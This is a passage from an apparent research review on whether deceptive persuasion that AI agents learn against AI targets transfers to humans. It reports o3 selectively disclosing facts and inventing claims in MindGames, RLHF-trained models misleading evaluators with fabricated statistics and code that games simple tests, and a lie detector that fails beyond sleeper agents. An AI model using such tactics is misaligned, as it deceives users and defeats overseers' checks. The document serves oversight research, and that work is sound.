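There is also a theoretical reason to expect varied targets to favour general tactics, even if the sender can tell the targets apart. Suppose a sender has a trick that suits one target, and at first uses it 100 times as often as a general tactic. Each round of practice with that target multiplies the trick's weight by 1.6 and the general tactic's weight by 1.5. After 30 rounds with that target alone, the sender uses the trick about 700 times as often as the general tactic.

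If the sender divides the same 30 rounds equally between two targets, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 15 rounds of practice. The general tactic still gets 30 and ends up about 1.7 times as common as either trick. If the tricks had started 10,000 times as common as the general tactic, the sender would have needed five targets for the general tactic to become more common than each trick.

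*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off in a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking (reasoning about what will earn reward). The rarer this reasoning is at the start of training, the more diverse the training must be for it to dominate by the end. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a broader framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

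Neither work is about persuasion, but the trade-off should apply to any tactic that works on many targets, whether honest or deceptive. A developer who varies the targets to stop a model from learning strange exploits may therefore make the model better at misleading new targets.

### Why these gains carried over better

Most of the persuaders kept a substantial part of their gains, but He and colleagues' hidden side kept none of its gain from reinforcement learning when it faced Qwen3.8. Different measures of success may explain some of this gap. Cheng and You counted any movement in the target's position, as did Han and colleagues, but a hidden player has to change enough votes to survive, so it could make every listener slightly less suspicious and still lose.

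Liu and colleagues' results show that persuasion can affect a target's beliefs and decisions differently. When they doubled the weight of the belief score in the reward, the target was just as receptive at the end of the conversation, but full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30%. The hidden side in He and colleagues' study may likewise have kept some influence over beliefs that its win rate didn't show. But Liu and colleagues also counted decisions, and their sender did well with new targets, so measurement can't be the whole explanation.

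The targets also had different reasons to resist. A villager in Werewolf can lose the game by trusting the wrong player. Han and colleagues' targets started out disagreeing, but they were instructed to be sensible and consider the quality of the arguments, and they lost nothing by agreeing. Liu and colleagues' targets were more stubborn, but they too had instructions about when to give in. Those instructions stay the same when a different model plays the target, whereas a new opponent in a hidden-role game may look for different signs of guilt.

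Unlike hidden players, persuaders can often succeed without misleading anyone, which is probably the biggest difference between them. Someone who argues that a higher minimum wage reduces employment may have a reasonable case, and that should have some effect on any target that can follow it. A hidden player has to make others believe something false about its role, and some of them may hold information that contradicts it. Much of what the persuaders learned may be ordinary competence, such as asking what worries the target and addressing it. If this also worked on unfamiliar targets, the result would be unsurprising and would tell us little about deception.

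Invented evidence can work on a language model as well, at least when the model can't check it. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B, which had no special training in persuasion, played a con artist asking for money from a target that had $100. It claimed to have a new report from a charity watchdog and later said that a sponsor would match donations. The target had instructions to reason like a Bayesian, but it treated the report as credible and agreed to give $20, then $30. Bayes' rule didn't protect the target because it was wrong about who was writing to it.

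Success at this task could also depend on the target. As the con artist, Claude Sonnet 4 had little success against Bayesian targets but considerable success against targets that followed Grether's rule. Nobody had trained either model for the task, so these results can't show whether a gain from learning to mislead carries over.

The persuasion studies don't report how much of each sender's improvement came from misleading arguments. Researchers could find out by training one group of senders to argue for true claims and another to argue for false ones, then testing both on new targets. If the senders trained on false claims kept much less of their improvement, that would suggest the skill that carried over in the existing experiments was mostly honest argument.

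## Whether what works on AI targets works on people

All of those persuasion experiments used computer programs as targets. People read more slowly, forget more and can become suspicious, so the same tactic might work better or worse on them. The game MindGames allows a fairly direct comparison because researchers have run it with both a bot and people as the target.

### One game with two kinds of target

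In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader and a target discussed three policy proposals, and the target then chose one. Each proposal raised, lowered or had no effect on each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target liked, disliked or didn't care about each of these things. The persuader knew all nine effects, while the target started out knowing five.

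The game below follows these rules and resembles the example Moore and colleagues give. The target likes all three things, so every increase adds a point to a proposal's value and every decrease subtracts one. An asterisk marks an effect the target doesn't know at first.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1 | 0 | −1* |
| Development speed | +1* | +1* | 0 |
| Public trust | +1 | +1* | +1 |
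| Value on what the target knows at first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value after the target learns A's speed and C's safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value after the target learns everything | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. Revealing that A speeds up development only produces a tie between A and C. If the persuader also reveals that C reduces safety, A becomes the best proposal the target knows of. But if the target then learns that B increases both speed and trust, it will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the two facts about A and C and withhold the two about B. This selective disclosure leaves the target wrongly believing that A is best, even if everything the persuader says is true.

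All the games share this structure, so neither silence nor full disclosure works. A persuader that names one of the nine effects at random, *n* times over, wins with probability:

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first part is the chance that the persuader never names either of B's hidden advantages. The part in brackets is the chance that it then names both facts it needs. The result is highest at *n* = 6, at 7.5%.

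In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest value given the information it had. If proposals tied, it kept the one it had initially preferred. It answered questions about its information and preferences but volunteered nothing. It accepted whatever the persuader told it about the nine effects and ignored all other arguments. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in the "revealed" condition but had to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

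The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The results for people playing against the bot come from an earlier study of 124 people, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
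| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing the bot's role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot in the hidden condition, o3 did no better than a persuader choosing facts at random. It disclosed too many facts (5.3 per game, compared with 2.5 for human persuaders) and asked too few questions (4.7, compared with 6.1). In one game it stated all nine effects, which by design makes the bot choose another proposal. o3 then tried to save its argument by claiming that the effects on safety were about three times as large as the others. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and the bot gave a stock reply.

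The earlier study suggests that o3's weakness was in deciding to ask, since an older model, o1-preview, had a similar problem. o1-preview normally won about 20% of hidden games, and a hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help. But when it could only disclose a fact or ask a question, it won 80% of 20 games. Both models are now old, and newer ones may ask the right questions without prompting.

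### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people, who were given assigned values and the same incomplete facts. They earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In the hidden condition, o3's success rate rose from 6% with the bot to 51% with people, although it now asked only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders could be chance in that condition (p = 0.10) but probably isn't in the revealed condition (p = 0.005).

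Moore and colleagues also worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden condition, the human persuaders' conversations had persuaded 34% of their human targets but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. o3's conversations would also have persuaded the bot 2% of the time in that condition, and 17% of the time in the revealed condition. o3 and the human persuaders might have talked differently to a bot, but the gap between the bot and the human targets is too large for that to matter much.

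People chose the same proposal as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in another 20%, and one that was better for them once all the facts were counted in the remaining 19%. They practically never did worse, so their choices don't suggest that they were gullible.

The worked game shows how this can happen. With all the facts counted, A is worth 1 to the target and C is worth 0, so a target who moves from C to A gains, even while missing out on B. After learning only that A speeds up development, the bot rates A and C equally and stays with C. A person might reasonably choose A in a tie because the persuader evidently cares about it. Part of the difference between people and the bot therefore comes from the bot's rule of keeping its current choice in a tie. People also told persuaders what they wanted without being asked, so o3 could skip asking, the step it had failed at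 with the bot.

o3 also told people things that had no basis in the game. It warned one target, who was choosing a school lunch menu, that the rival proposal would cause 15–20% food waste, and that person came round. It told another that school dietitians had drafted its preferred plan, and that person wasn't convinced. The bot would have ignored both claims. This is false signalling in ordinary conversation, but nobody has tested how often o3 would have succeeded without it.

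Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have succeeded by flooding people with information. Its messages were about three times as long as those of human persuaders. But in the role-play experiment, longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for whether the persuader was o3 or a person, and the number of facts disclosed made no clear difference.

In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also change what the target cared about. o3 succeeded 94% of the time in the revealed condition, but in only 18 games (17 of 18).

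The number is so small because Moore and colleagues excluded any game in which the target's first choice wasn't the best one by its own values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed role-play games and 224 of the 370 in the third experiment. In the third experiment, it also removed a much larger share of o3's games (72% in the hidden condition and 78% in the revealed one) than of the human persuaders' games (45% and 52%). The remaining targets were probably more attentive than average, and o3 and the human persuaders may not have faced equally attentive targets.

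When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed condition of both experiments. In the third experiment, o3 also clearly beat them in the hidden condition, but its own results no longer differed significantly between the two conditions. The exclusions therefore cast doubt on the exact percentages but not on the main finding that o3 could persuade people after failing with the bot.

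A persuader's failure on an ideal reasoner is therefore poor evidence that it will fail on people. A safety test that used only the bot would have rated o3 harmless in the hidden condition.

The experiments don't measure whether a gain from training against the bot carries over to people, because nobody had trained o3 on the game. An agent trained against the bot would presumably learn to ask what the target knows and wants, then reveal the two useful facts. That should also work on many people, because the human targets mostly followed their values. But the agent would have no reason to learn to invent statistics, because they don't help against the bot.

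### Adversaries trained on a model of human choice

Another approach is to build the training target from records of what people do. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a small neural network to the choices people had made in a simple task, froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. They then tested the adversary on new people.

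In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares and sometimes earns a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares carry a reward, to try to make the player favour one of them. It must place exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the whole game, so neither is better overall.

The adversary learned to reward the favoured square when the player was likely to choose it and the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tended to return to the favoured square after an unrewarded try at the other, and the adversary then placed a reward behind the square they had just left. Every result the player saw was genuine, but together the results made one square seem more rewarding. This resembles selective disclosure, although Dezfouli and colleagues measured choices and didn't ask players what they believed.

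They also trained an adversary against a network fitted to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. The table shows how often each target chose the favoured square. Without any influence, the figure would be about 50%.

| Adversary trained on | Model of people | Real people | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of people | 76.4% | 70% | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learning | 58.1% | – | 73.4% |

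The adversary trained on the model of people had a retained gain of 20 ÷ 26.4, or 0.76, when tested on 157 real people, but only about 0.2 when tested on Q-learning. The adversary trained on Q-learning kept about a third of its effect when used on the model of people. Both adversaries faced the same task and had learned by the same method, so the difference must come from the targets. The adversary trained on the model of people had learned something specific to human habits, but it worked on many different people.

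The most deceptive behaviour appeared in a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them to a trustee. The amount sent triples, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the trustee and keep as much as possible. It started by repaying generously, especially when the investor was cautious. If someone sent 4 units, which became 12, it might return 9. It later cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the final round.

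The enemy in Sobel's model behaves this way, staying honest until it can gain enough from dishonesty. The adversary earned significantly more from 209 new investors than a trustee that made random repayments did, and also more than an adversary trained to equalise the two players' earnings. It earned slightly less from people than from the model it was trained against.

Training against a simulated person can also teach an agent tactics that fail on real people. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary may push the model into situations that were rare in the human data, where its predictions are poor. If the model happened to be easier to exploit there, reinforcement learning would favour those situations, and the resulting tactic would depend on an error in the simulation. The researchers used small networks partly to limit this problem, and their tasks allowed only a few possible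 moves. Simulating a person in an open conversation leaves far more room for such errors.

### Answers that look right to evaluators

Developers of language models routinely train them against a stand-in for human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has much the same role as a frozen opponent. An answer can score well because it is correct or because it only looks correct.

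Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happened. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a second model of the same size wrote programs and earned its reward by passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

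People then judged the answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

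| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Across all questions, people's approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they hadn't become lazy. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for being correct. Those models misled people much less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading answers.

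The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selectively quoted passages. Its arguments were also more consistent. Before training, it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first.

Training rewarded these models for behaviour that caused false beliefs, although nobody asked them to mislead anyone. This is deception on the broad definition, and it carried over from an automated target to people.

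The programming evidence is weaker because it comes from ten evaluators and the test comparing each person's error rate before and after training only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The models are small and several years old. Wen and colleagues don't report the gains in a form that lets us calculate how much of them carried over to people.

Even so, the stand-in for the programming evaluators was fairly accurate. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts. It agreed with people better than the full set of tests did (0.49), which means it reproduced some of the mistakes people made. An agent that exploited those mistakes in training could exploit them in people too.

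### Reasons to expect shared weaknesses, and reasons not to

Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries, and Wen and colleagues trained models, against targets that were each built to imitate people in one task. Language models used as Werewolf opponents or persuasion targets resemble people less directly, through the human writing they learned from. They may well accept an invented statistic for the same reason a person would, which is that statistics are usually genuine.

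The sender has learned from human writing as well, which may explain how o3, with no practice at the game, could persuade people. Moore and colleagues suggest that language models are good at taking advantage of cooperative listeners because they learned mostly from cooperative conversations. If so, a trained deceiver's success with people may come more from what it learned before it met an AI opponent than from training against one. To separate the two, experimenters would have to test the sender on people both before and after that training. One of the Werewolf studies made such a comparison with six human opponents, but the trained agent's advantage was about as large as its margin of error.

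Human ratings of recorded games can't replace tests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues asked evaluators to rate complete games of Werewolf on a five-point scale. Average ratings of the trained villagers' play rose from 1.43 to 2.52, but the evaluators could not be deceived because they could see every player's role and the villagers' private reasoning. The evaluators also may not all have been human. Zhang and colleagues describe them as invited participants, but one of their checks treats a language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as an evaluator.

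The villagers' rating for human-like play rose only slightly, from 1.64 to 2.00, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.067). The trained players still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. If trained werewolves do the same, people may become suspicious of them, as they did of the AI werewolves that all voted for the same player.

Differences in memory can make people either harder or easier to deceive than AI opponents. A frozen opponent retains nothing from earlier games, so the agent can use the same trick on it tens of thousands of times, while a person who has lost to the trick twice may recognise it the third time. Within a single game, however, a language model can compare every new statement with the full transcript, while people forget who said what. A person could therefore miss contradictions that would expose a liar to an AI opponent, and an agent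 that had learned to avoid them would be more careful than it needed to be with people.

Deceivers have an advantage over human targets because people read slowly. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The evaluators had three minutes. They could look up a quotation but couldn't easily find out what the model had left out. A language model would process the whole passage in seconds, so selective quotation that works on hurried people might fail against it.

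People also decide how carefully to listen. Moore and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that distinguishes thinking an argument through from relying on cues such as confidence or apparent expertise. They expect o3's advantage over human persuaders to shrink, and perhaps reverse, with people who think carefully. MindGames participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and had little to lose by agreeing. Someone who knows that an AI is trying to get their vote or their savings has more reason to listen critically.

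### When the person can check

An overseer is a person who approves or rejects what an AI system does. Unlike a Werewolf player, an overseer can usually postpone the decision, ask for evidence and keep records. Each of these makes some kinds of deception harder.

Selective disclosure in MindGames would fail if the target could look up all nine effects, because it would then choose B whatever the persuader said. An overseer who can't look up the facts may still be able to demand them and treat a refusal as a sign that they are unfavorable, as in the game with the face-down cards. Records of past conversations help against invented facts. One listener might accept a claim about school dietitians, but someone comparing many conversations could find that the supposed details change from one to the next.

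But the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were already overseers of a sort. They could consult the passage or run the program, and the trained models misled them anyway. One wrong program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests that came with the problem. It would have had about a 2% chance of passing three official tests picked at random. Before training, the model had written a program for the same problem that passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

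The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but what it learned carried over to them because it had practised on simple tests, and people also write simple tests. More simple tests would have added little protection. An overseer would do better with tests chosen at random from a large set, or written by someone who knows which inputs people tend to neglect. Keeping some of these tests out of training would also help, since a model can learn to satisfy any fixed check that affects its reward.

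Overseers may also want to examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is misleading them. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a particular trigger. On the models trained with RLHF, the detector did little better than guessing. It may have picked up the sleeper agent's response to the trigger, and a model that has merely learned which wrong answers people accept might have no comparable signal.
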